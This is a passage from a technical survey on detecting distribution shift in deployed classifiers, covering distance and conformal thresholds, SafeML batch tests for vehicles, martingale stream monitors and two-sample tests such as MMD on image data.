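| 1,086 | 5.5% | 10% |

EcoTrust should be near the bottom left of this table. Its inputs are four weather measurements, the river's discharge and gage height, and some statistics derived from the flow, so it probably has closer to ten features than fifty. Consecutive days resemble each other, so the 1,086 days amount to fewer independent points, but there is no sign of serious bias in the test results. When Yu and colleagues widened the tail from 1% to 20% of training days, the share of test days flagged at The Dalles rose from 1.2% to 16.6%. Bias also can't explain the ten stations, since the gate flagged them even with a 1% tail.

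This problem is worse for image and text models, which often represent an input with hundreds of features. With 512 features and 1,000 training points, the average distance for ordinary new inputs would be about twice that for training inputs. Other distance detectors also take their thresholds from training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes one that measures the distance from an input to its K-th nearest training neighbour and sets the threshold so that 95% to 99% of training samples pass.

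A poor covariance estimate can also rank inputs in the wrong order, which changing the threshold will not fix. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested this on a chatbot that has to recognise requests outside its range. They trained a language model on five examples of each type of request and calculated distances from its 768 features. With only 60 points, the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, so they used a pseudoinverse instead. The detector then had to flag 38% of ordinary requests to catch 95% of the out-of-range ones. When they kept the same model but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 points, the share of ordinary requests flagged fell to 4%.

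A chatbot's developer would not normally have those 30,000 points. Talur and colleagues address this with shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simple matrix that gives every feature the same variance and no correlations. In their main comparison, shrinkage reduced false alarms from 36% to 19%, still with five examples of each type.

### A threshold from held-out points

The threshold itself is easier to repair. The developer fits m and S on one part of the source data and sets the threshold with another part, so that neither the held-out points nor new inputs have influenced the fit. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this method, which works with any score and does not require Gaussian data. With n held-out points, a new input gets the p-value

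(1 + number of held-out points at least as far away) / (n + 1),

and the gate flags it if this is 0.05 or less. If the input comes from the source, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 distances, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

With n held-out points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A gate with a 5% limit therefore cannot flag any input when there are fewer than 19 points. With exactly 19, it flags only inputs that are farther away than all of them.

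Randomisation gets around this minimum. With nine held-out points, a gate could toss a coin whenever an input is farther than all nine, and flag the input on heads. The false-alarm rate would be 5%, but the gate would miss at least half of all strange inputs, however strange they were. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, conclude that randomisation can allow otherwise impossible detections but does not generally replace a larger held-out sample.

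The 5% is also an average over all the held-out samples a developer might have drawn. A deployed gate reuses one sample, and Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample gives too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use. If the scores are continuous and the points independent, the gate's actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is 0.05 × (n + 1) rounded down. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) checked this on over half a million images of house numbers, and the results closely matched the theory.

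With 99 held-out points, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and 95% of samples give a rate between 1.7% and 10%. With 19 held-out points, about one sample in seven gives a rate above 10%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.7 percentage points requires 999 held-out points.

A developer who wants more assurance can choose a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure that uses at least 45 held-out points to keep the actual false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 90% confidence. With 99 points, the threshold has to be the second-largest held-out distance instead of the fifth-largest. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%, but the gate will miss more of the inputs it should catch. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the same beta distribution for a different task, making sure that a classifier's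 set of possible answers includes the right one. It chooses the least strict setting that meets a stated target and confidence.

The block of 488 days from 2011 to 2014 that EcoTrust used to fit the risk estimate could have served this purpose. If those days were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1 percentage point. But they come from only four seasons, and one unusually dry year could affect a quarter of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

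Setting the threshold with held-out points limits only false refusals. It does not limit the share of harmful inputs that pass, and if the population shifts while each input still looks ordinary, every input can pass.

### Distance or confidence

A classifier already produces a confidence for every answer, so a distance gate should add information beyond that. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared how well confidence and distance separate wrong answers from right ones. The classifier was right on 92.9% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The probability that a random wrong answer looked more suspicious than a random right one was 0.923 for confidence and 0.822 for distance. A logistic regression on distance, confidence and entropy (a measure of how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes) reached 0.881, which is worse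 than confidence alone.

Gogulapati also chose acceptance thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with 95% confidence across all 315 rules compared. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, the confidence rule accepted 84.8% of test images and the distance rule 62.0%. With 250 calibration images, the confidence rule still accepted 70.8%, but no distance rule met the requirement.

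The requirement is hard to meet with so few images. Because the guarantee covers 315 rules at once, a rule has to accept at least 171 calibration images without error to get its upper bound below 5%. With one error, it has to accept about 220 of the 250. A score will therefore fail if it ranks even a few mistakes among its most trusted images.

These results come from one training run, and the full calibration set contained only 81 errors. The distance was simpler than Mahalanobis distance because it measured how far an image's features were from the average for its predicted class without accounting for correlations between features. Most importantly, Gogulapati tested no shifted images, so the experiment shows only that this distance predicted mistakes poorly on familiar data.

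EcoTrust's results on familiar data are similar. At The Dalles, the cost per day was 0.416 with Chow's rule and 0.567 with EcoTrust, although EcoTrust's risk estimate was slightly better at ranking errors. EcoTrust's threshold required it to detect risks of around 1%, and 1,195 days with about 98 errors is very little data for that. Removing any one group of signals, including distance, barely changed the cost. Distance became useful only on the other rivers, where the model was often wrong but Chow's rule still let it decide on most days. A sensible design would use confidence for familiar inputs and a separate distance threshold to check for unfamiliar ones.

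### Likelihood of the input and the answer together

Distance from the training inputs does not reflect how hard the task is. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) found the same weakness in a related measure, the likelihood of an input under a model of the training data, for neural networks that predict physical systems such as waves and fluid flows. In one fluid-flow experiment, the group of inputs with the highest likelihoods still had large prediction errors. They trained a second model to estimate the joint likelihood of the input and the network's prediction, and this joint likelihood tracked the errors much more closely.

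Their gate takes 32 examples from the training set and flags a new case if its log-likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for those examples. With only four examples, it flagged many more cases. Because the likelihood model learned from the training set, it may assign these examples higher likelihoods than new data, just as Mahalanobis distances are too small for training points. On the wave problem, an error counted as large if it was above the 95th percentile of errors on the examples that set the threshold. The gate passed 4% of test cases despite a large error and flagged 10.5% despite a small one.

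If correct answers are available for about 64 target cases, Raonić and colleagues also fit an exponential curve that converts likelihood into expected error. The curve predicted an error of 0.10 ± 0.02 for one wave, where the actual error was 0.097, and 0.21 ± 0.02 for another that was flagged as unfamiliar, where the actual error was 0.227. They call the likelihood a certificate, but the formula behind it is a heuristic, and the curve does not guarantee a limit on the error of a new case.

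## Vehicles: choosing a batch size and watching a continuous stream

A car's camera can record 30 images a second, so a gate in a vehicle can compare a batch of images from a few seconds of driving with the source data instead of testing each image on its own. The designer has to choose the batch size and deal with the false alarms that accumulate when a car repeats the comparison all day.

### SafeML

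In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed a gate of this kind for classifiers. During development, engineers store the cumulative distribution of each feature for each class in the training data. In use, the system collects inputs in a buffer, groups them by predicted class, and measures how far each feature's distribution has moved from the stored one. If the distance is small, the car keeps relying on the classifier. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more data, and if it is far too large, the system asks the driver to take over.

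Grouping images by the classifier's predictions helps expose mistakes. If the classifier labels an unknown sign as a 60 km/h limit, the "60" group fills up with images that don't look like the 60 signs in the training data.

SafeML and its later versions offer several distances between two cumulative distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them. Cramér-von Mises adds up the squared gaps, and Anderson-Darling does the same with more weight on the tails.

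Aslansefat and colleagues also convert the distance into an estimate of accuracy, but without a guarantee. Their formula describes the errors of a classifier that separates two overlapping classes, but they apply it to the training and field versions of a single class, where it no longer bounds the error. On an artificial dataset, a linear classifier's lowest accuracy over ten test folds was 51%, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimate of 77% and another of their measures gave 99%. Such overestimates are dangerous because they lead to false acceptances.

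*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to images of German traffic signs, with a buffer of only 15 images. It added a significance test for each distance and discarded any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more. A buffer of 15 will often be too small for a real difference to reach significance, so this step can discard evidence of a shift. It can also keep distances that reflect only noise, because the comparison covers 900 pixels in three colours, and about 135 of the 2,700 distances would pass a 5% test even with no shift.

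They left the buffer size and the thresholds to safety experts, and assumed that the driver has enough time to respond.

### From 91 samples to 120

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, set out to replace those expert guesses with a procedure. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and trained classifiers to recognise three driving styles. The "safe" driver stayed 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign. The "moderate" driver kept to the limit but ignored half of the signs. The "dangerous" driver went 30% over the limit, ignored every sign and left no gap to other cars. The styles were a convenient way to get data with known labels and were not intended as a realistic model of risk.

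To choose the batch size, they used power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two means in standard deviations. For a 5% test with 80% power and two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

samples per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

They ran the analysis for each driving style, and the largest sample size it gave was 91. They multiplied this by a safety factor of 1.3 and settled on 120, which matched the four-second batches they were already collecting at 30 frames a second.

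With the settings above, 91 samples per group are enough to detect a d of about 0.42. Detecting a shift half as large would take about 360 per group. The calculation therefore depends on the choice of d, which should be the smallest shift that would make the classifier unsafe. Farhad and colleagues instead used the difference between their training and test sets, which may be unrelated to harm. Cohen's d also compares only means. If a feature's spread doubles but its mean stays the same, d is zero and no batch size is large enough to detect the change.

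### A threshold that depends on the batch

To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues took the test data that the classifier got wrong and measured their distance from a sample of the training data. They started with the average of these distances, then raised the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and counted the alarms at each step. Starting from the average is lenient, because roughly half of all equally bad batches would fall below it.

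The misclassified data did lie further away. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, their average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.083, compared with 0.019 for correctly classified data. The misclassified group was much smaller, which could have inflated its distance, so Farhad and colleagues repeated the comparison with groups of equal size. The misclassified data were still further away at every size, but their measured distance increased with sample size.

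Some of that growth comes from the formulas. The Anderson-Darling and Cramér-von Mises statistics include the sample size as a factor, so the same real difference gives a larger number in a larger sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, by contrast, is larger in smaller samples when nothing has changed. Against a very large training set, it averages about 0.87/√n, which is 0.02 for 2,000 independent points and 0.08 for 120. A threshold of 0.083 would therefore flag more than a third of 120-point batches with no shift. This may partly explain why Farhad and colleagues found workable thresholds for the other three distances but not for Kolmogorov-Smirnov.

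A designer can avoid the problem by measuring distances for many source batches of the same size the car will use and setting the threshold from those distances.

### What the batches could show

Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as good if the classifier was right on 80% of its frames, or 96 out of 120, and as bad if the classifier was wrong on every frame. They chose this extreme definition to keep false alarms low. It also makes the test easy, because batches with total failure should be the furthest from the training data. A batch with 50% accuracy would be a serious problem on the road, but it counted as neither good nor bad, so the reported detection rates don't measure how often the gate would catch it.

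The gate separated good and bad batches reasonably well for the moderate driver, but even on this easy test, its trade-off between detections and false alarms was "exceptionally worse" for the dangerous driver. Results were similar in two other simulated towns. A gate that performs worst in the most dangerous conditions needs a separate threshold for them, or a rule against relying on the classifier there.

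The classifier's errors must come in long runs, because the simulation produced enough batches with all 120 frames misclassified to plot a detection rate. If frames were independent, even a classifier that was right only one time in five would produce such a batch about twice in a trillion.

This is expected with video, where each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. Suppose a measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the next frame, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further frame. Then 120 frames estimate an average about as precisely as 7 independent ones, and the car would need nearly a minute of frames to match 91 independent samples. Even a four-second batch is a long wait in traffic, since a car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in that time.

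Correlation between frames can also cause false refusals. A car waiting at a red light records 120 almost identical frames, and their distribution differs greatly from that of the whole training set, even though the situation is ordinary.

The traffic-sign experiment had a similar limitation. The classifier was right on 99.73% of images, which left too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues treated one class of sign as unknown to the classifier. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, with most of the errors coming from the unknown class, and a suitable threshold completely separated the correct and incorrect groups. A real car would more likely meet one unknown sign among many familiar ones, and a batch average could easily hide it.

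SafeML has since spread to other uses. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists robotics and drone inspection of offshore wind turbines, and notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method. But *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes choosing a threshold as a challenge. Farhad and colleagues measured both kinds of error in simulation, but their procedure does not guarantee a limit on either.

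### Thirty tests in two minutes

A vehicle repeats its test with every new batch. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty tests is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79.

With four-second batches, thirty tests take two minutes. An hour of driving would produce about 45 false alarms, and drivers would soon ignore them. Making each test stricter would only delay the false alarms if the level stayed fixed above zero. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test run repeatedly on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable.

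Monitors based on martingales avoid this. They track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each new observation, that the data have shifted. If there is no shift, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. A sequence with this property is a martingale. If the data have shifted and the gambler bets well, the wealth tends to grow.

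Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich. If the wealth starts at 1 and can't go below zero, the probability that it ever reaches C in a fair game is at most 1/C. For example, if many gamblers play and each stops on reaching 100, the game is still fair, so their average wealth is still 1. At most 1% of them can have reached 100, because otherwise the average would be above 1. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks it.

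### Guessing which image is newer

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) built such a monitor for robots with cameras. At each step, the monitor shuffles a new image with a held-out image from the source data, and a small neural network predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, no matter how good it is. The network keeps training as images arrive, so it can learn to tell old from new if the camera has moved or the light has faded.

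After n predictions, S of them correct, the wealth is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

A correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, which average to 1. With a threshold of 100, the earliest possible alarm comes after 13 correct predictions in a row.

The main tests simulated an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. When Luo and colleagues tilted the camera slightly, the monitor detected all 100 shifts, raising an alarm after 21.8 steps on average. In 300 runs without a shift, it raised two false alarms (0.67%), which is consistent with the 1% limit, although each run lasted only 200 steps.

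Luo and colleagues also tested a gradual change from day to night. The aircraft's vision system consistently failed after about 6:20 pm. The monitor raised its alarm at 5:12 pm on average, while an older martingale method did so at 7:25 pm, after the failure. In a single trial with a real robot practising docking, they covered a little more of the docking target after each attempt. The monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot failed at attempt 30.

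Each step in the aircraft tests is a whole taxi run. Luo and colleagues randomly chose one of the roughly 30 images from each run, because images from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence. By that standard, SafeML's 120 frames from one four-second clip would count as a single observation. Using one image per run makes the monitor slower. Twenty-two taxi runs might take one aircraft several days, though a large fleet could complete them in an hour. Luo and colleagues say the monitor should inform decisions about later deployments, not trigger an intervention in the middle of a run.

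The 1% limit also holds only if each prediction has an even chance of being right, regardless of earlier results. This is true if every comparison uses a new held-out image. The day-to-night experiment had 213 held-out images for 361 evening ones, so a full run would have to reuse some. If the held-out images differ slightly from the source population by chance, the network can exploit the same difference repeatedly.

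### Small references and late shifts

Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 address this problem. They reduce each input to a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, and rank that score among those of a reference sample from the source. With no shift, the average rank is in the middle, and the gambler bets that it will be higher or lower.

Older conformal test martingales added each new score to the reference. After a shift, the reference fills up with shifted data, so further shifted data no longer look unusual. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) keep the reference fixed instead. They show that doing this naively produces too many false alarms, especially with a small reference. They correct for this by penalizing each bet according to how far the reference might be from the true source distribution.

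A standard 95% confidence limit on that error is √(ln 40 / (2n)) for n reference scores, which is 0.04 for 1,000 scores and 0.30 for 20. With 20 scores, the average rank would have to move from 0.5 to above 0.8 or below 0.2 before the gambler could expect to make money.

In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) avoid the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each possible next rank, given all the earlier ones. If many new scores have already landed between the same two reference scores, the next one is more likely to land there too, even without a shift. Betting against these probabilities is fair however often one reuses the reference. They compared the methods on small photographs with severe corruptions such as blur and noise. The table gives the number of corrupted images needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

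| Reference images | Growing reference | Fixed reference with a charge (Shaer and colleagues) | Exact rank probabilities (Kuang and Xia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

The guarantees differ slightly. Kuang and Xia limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% on average over all the reference samples that could have been drawn, while Shaer and colleagues limit it to 5% for each individual reference sample, except for a small fraction of them.

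A shift can take longer to detect when it comes late. A car may drive normally for months before its camera degrades, and a gambler who pays for every bet loses money throughout that time. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured the delay for the method of Shaer and colleagues, with 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation. The typical delay was 24 observations when the shift was present from the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

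Their solution divides the initial stake among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time and keeps the money safe until then, so a gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. On photographs with a shift after 8,000 clean images, this reduced the typical delay from 245 images to 51. Detection still takes longer when the shift comes later, because later gamblers start with smaller shares. Liu and colleagues prove that for any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the shift.

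Other monitors look for the cause of a shift or use correct labels as they arrive. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several martingales at once to identify the cause, so that engineers know what to repair. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the source data to allow for mild changes in the inputs, and raises an alarm only if the labelled results still don't fit. An alarm while the inputs look unchanged probably means concept shift, which the camera monitor could not detect.

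### When the monitor stays silent

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not false acceptances, so the camera monitor may never detect a small shift. Its wealth tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, because a wrong prediction lowers wealth more than a correct one raises it. No network can pick the newer image with a probability above 0.5 plus the total variation distance (TV) between source and target. If the TV is 0.05, accuracy is at most 55%, and the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is below 7%, however long it runs. A TV of 0.05 can still add five percentage points to a model's error rate. With smaller bets, the monitor would detect smaller shifts but take longer to detect large ones.

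A large shift can also go undetected if the score doesn't reflect it. When Kuang and Xia increased a score's spread by half without moving its centre, monitors that bet on the average rank detected almost none of the shifts in 1,000 observations, because high and low ranks cancelled out. A monitor that bet on the distance from the middle detected nearly all of them, as did one that split its stake between the two bets.

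Monitors can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports that an older martingale monitor raised an alarm in only a small fraction of 50 runs in which a change in the mix of classes reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

More target data can't always make up for a small reference. Kuang and Xia prove that if a monitor keeps false alarms within 5% for every possible source distribution, its chance of ever detecting a shift of μ standard deviations in normally distributed scores is at most

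Φ(√n × μ − 1.645),

where n is the number of reference scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 20 reference scores and a shift of half a standard deviation, the limit is 72%, even if the monitor runs forever. An endless stream eventually reveals the target distribution exactly, but it adds nothing to what 20 scores say about the source. With 50 reference scores the limit rises to 97%.

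The absence of an alarm is evidence only against shifts that the monitor would probably have detected by then. In the test with 4,000 normal observations, Liu and colleagues' monitor detected 90% of shifts of one standard deviation within 72 observations. If an engineer suspects that a repair has just shifted the scores by that much, 72 observations without an alarm are good evidence that it hasn't. They provide no evidence about a change in spread, which the monitor could miss indefinitely.

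## Image classifiers: shift tests from ten samples to ten thousand

A monitor that reduces each image to one score can detect only the shifts that change the score. Comparing whole images avoids this limit, but even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and a shift that is obvious in one of them can be lost in the noise of the rest. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) tested a range of compromises between these extremes, and later studies have often copied its design.

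### A short vector, then a two-sample test

Their pipeline reduces each image to a short vector and then runs a two-sample test on the source and target vectors. They compared several ways to get the vector:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the 32 directions in which source images vary most.
- A random projection takes 32 random weighted sums of the pixels.
- An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a few values, here 32, and tries to rebuild it from them. They used one trained autoencoder and one with random weights.
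- The deployed classifier supplies its own output, either its probabilities for the ten classes or just the predicted class.

One test was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within and between the two samples. Recomputing it after shuffling the source and target labels many times shows how large the MMD would be by chance. The other was a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each component of the vector. Since K components give K chances of a false alarm, this test rejected equality only if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/K.

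They also tried a domain classifier, a network trained to distinguish source images from target images. It trains on half of the data, and if it classifies the other half more accurately than chance, the distributions differ.

Rabanser and colleagues used images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotation and zoom, adversarial changes (small alterations that make a classifier fail) and the removal of one class. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They repeated each test on five random splits, with 10 to 10,000 target images.

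### What ten or fifty images can show

The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each of four methods in *Failing Loudly* detected at the 5% level. *Failing Loudly* tested MMD on samples of at most 1,000 images because the method requires a lot of computation.

| Method | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
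| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 40% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 22% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing class probabilities gave the best results overall, and it is convenient because every classifier already produces them. But it still missed four in five shifts with 10 images and more than half with 50. A rule that permits deployment whenever the test detects no shift would have permitted it in all of those cases.

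The averages cover very different shifts. When the target contained only one class, tests on class probabilities detected the shift every time with 20 or more images. When one class was missing, the detection rate was 7% with 50 to 200 images, 33% with 500, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

A short calculation explains these numbers. If ten classes are equally common, removing one is a shift of 0.10 in total variation distance (TV). A good classifier gives that class a probability near 1 for its members and near 0 for everything else, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for that component is also about 0.10. With ten components, each test needs a p-value below 0.005. For n target images and a much larger source sample, that requires an observed distance of about 1.73/√n, which is 0.12 for 200 images and 0.08 for 500. Removing a whole class should therefore become detectable between 200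 and 500 images. Removing half of it is a shift of about 0.05 and should take well over 1,000. The tests were split equally between removing all, half and a tenth of the class, so the observed rates are close to what the formula predicts.

The same limit applies to any shift that affects a tenth of the images, because such a shift can't move a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by more than 0.10. With 50 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected 24% of the shifts in their 10% group, but that group includes two combined shifts that change much more than a tenth of the batch. Without those two, the rate works out at 5–10%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

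The domain classifier does badly on small samples because it uses half the images for training. If ten images are left for testing, five from each dataset, it must classify at least nine correctly for the result to be significant.

With enough data, the tests also found shifts that nobody had simulated. They flagged the standard split between MNIST's training and test images, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier. Photographs of objects from new angles also triggered the test without reducing accuracy. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling by hand the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then checking the model's accuracy on them. Those images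 are the least typical of the source, so the model's error rate may be higher on them than on the whole batch.

### Why extra dimensions hurt

MMD on raw pixels was one of the weaker methods. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that MMD did not deserve its reputation for coping well with many dimensions.

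Suppose that the source has d independent features, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The target is identical except that the mean of its first feature is 1. Adding more features does not change the gap between the two distributions. With a Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2d)), Reddi and colleagues' approximation gives

MMD² ≈ 1 / (e × (d + 2)),

where e is 2.718. The width of this kernel, √d, grows in step with the typical distance between two points, as it does under the usual rule of setting the width to the median distance. Each feature adds about 2 to the squared distance between two random points, while the shift adds only 1 in total. The more features there are, the less the shift affects any similarity score.

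The random error in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly. With n points on each side and no shift, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate of MMD² is about √8 / (e × n × √d). Dividing the signal by this noise gives

signal / noise ≈ n / √(8d).

The next table gives the exact values for this kernel with 50 points on each side. These differ slightly from the approximations when there are few features. The last column is the approximate chance that a test at the 5% level detects the shift.

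| Features | True MMD² | Standard deviation of the estimate | Signal / noise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.0065 | 5.0 | over 90% |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0021 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00066 | 0.55 | 14% |

A test that used only the first feature would detect the shift more than 99% of the time, regardless of the number of other features. MMD tests for differences in every direction at once, and with 100 times as many features it needs about ten times as many samples for the same signal-to-noise ratio.

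Changing the kernel width doesn't stop the MMD test from losing power as dimension grows. In Reddi and colleagues' simulations, power fell at every width they tried, and a kernel that is too narrow makes MMD shrink exponentially with dimension.

They give two reasons why the problem had gone unnoticed. One is that the error in an MMD estimate has an upper limit that does not depend on dimension, which many people took as evidence that the test worked equally well in any dimension. But the error can still be larger than the true value, and an estimate with an error of 0.0007 is of little use when the true value is 0.0004.

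The other reason is the choice of examples. In a 2012 experiment, Arthur Gretton and colleagues moved the mean by 1 in every feature, so the squared distance between the distributions grew in proportion to the number of features, and power fell only slowly. In another 2012 paper, some of the same researchers moved only one feature, and power dropped fast. Neither paper justified its choice. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant as features are added, because it determines how hard the two distributions are to tell apart.

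*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that counts how often the nearest neighbour of a source point is another source point. The simulations used 250 points on each side and up to 2,500 features. When the gap between the means was held fixed, MMD detected the shift more often than the proposed test did. When the variance of every feature changed, the proposed test stayed powerful in all dimensions. However, the divergence between the distributions grew with every added feature, so this result is weak evidence of how well the test detects a change confined to a few features.

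Shifts are easier to detect in images than in data with as many independent features, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a rotation or blur changes many of them together. This helps to explain why MMD on raw pixels still detected some shifts from 50 images.

### What the short vector leaves out

Reducing the dimension removes noise, but it helps only if the reduced data still contain the shift. A random projection often removes the shift along with the noise. In the example with 1,000 features, projecting onto 32 random directions keeps on average 3.2% of the squared gap between the means, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 0.55 to about 0.10. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation in the source data, which may not include the direction of the shift.

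Many different images share the same short vector, so a population of images can change without the vectors changing. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed changes of this kind for two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 features, then computes 18 outputs as weighted sums of those features. Because 18 sums can't depend on every direction in a 1,024-dimensional space, the researchers could move the features a long way while keeping all 18 outputs the same to within 10⁻¹³. They then ran an approximate MMD test on 200 images from each side of the comparison. The test raised an alarm for all six changes when applied to 64 principal components of the features, but for none when applied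 to the five outputs under study.

For this classifier, the output monitor gave the more useful result, because a shift that changes none of the outputs can't change a diagnosis. The PCA monitor also missed some changes, raising no alarm in six attempts when Badea and colleagues moved the features in a direction outside the 64 components.

A miss of that kind can matter because the shift may make the predicted probabilities less accurate. This happened in a follow-up with two other networks, when the researchers shifted the features just enough to add a constant to each output. The monitor on the features detected none of the six changes, while the monitor on the outputs detected all four of the larger ones.

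On ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and changes in brightness, the PCA monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Badea and colleagues tested whether the size of each signal could predict the rise in the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) for kinds of distortion left out of the fitting. Despite the PCA monitor's more frequent alarms, its signals did no better than guessing the average rise. Predictions based on the change in the mean predicted probability had less than half the typical error of that guess (0.007 against 0.015).

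The order of the signals reversed when the harm was a loss in the classifiers' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. MMD on the principal components was the best predictor of the size of that loss, while the change in mean probability was worse than guessing. A developer therefore has to decide which errors matter before choosing the vector.

### A window of images or one image at a time

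An approach that needs less computation is to score each image for uncertainty, as an outlier detector does, and compare the average score in a window of recent images with the average on the source data. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023) found that this approach can miss population shifts that their own detector finds.

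The detector uses the classifier's confidence, which is high when the predicted probabilities are concentrated on a few classes. It sets ten confidence thresholds on source images, so that a known share of those images passes each one. It then counts how many images in the new window pass each threshold and averages the shortfalls from the expected shares. Because it compares ten points of the distribution, it can detect that the most confident images have disappeared even if average confidence has hardly changed.

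They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 49,000 source images. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and photographs chosen to be difficult. For one network, ResNet50, the table shows the probability that a shifted window looks more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Images in the window | Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector | Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on class probabilities | Average of single-image uncertainty |
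|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The detector's advantage over single-image scores depends on the network. On the other two networks, those scores reached 0.97 to 0.99 with 1,000 images, but they were still clearly behind the detector with 50. The detector is also much faster because it stores only its thresholds and the expected shares. With a million source images, it took half a millisecond per decision, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method took 97 seconds.

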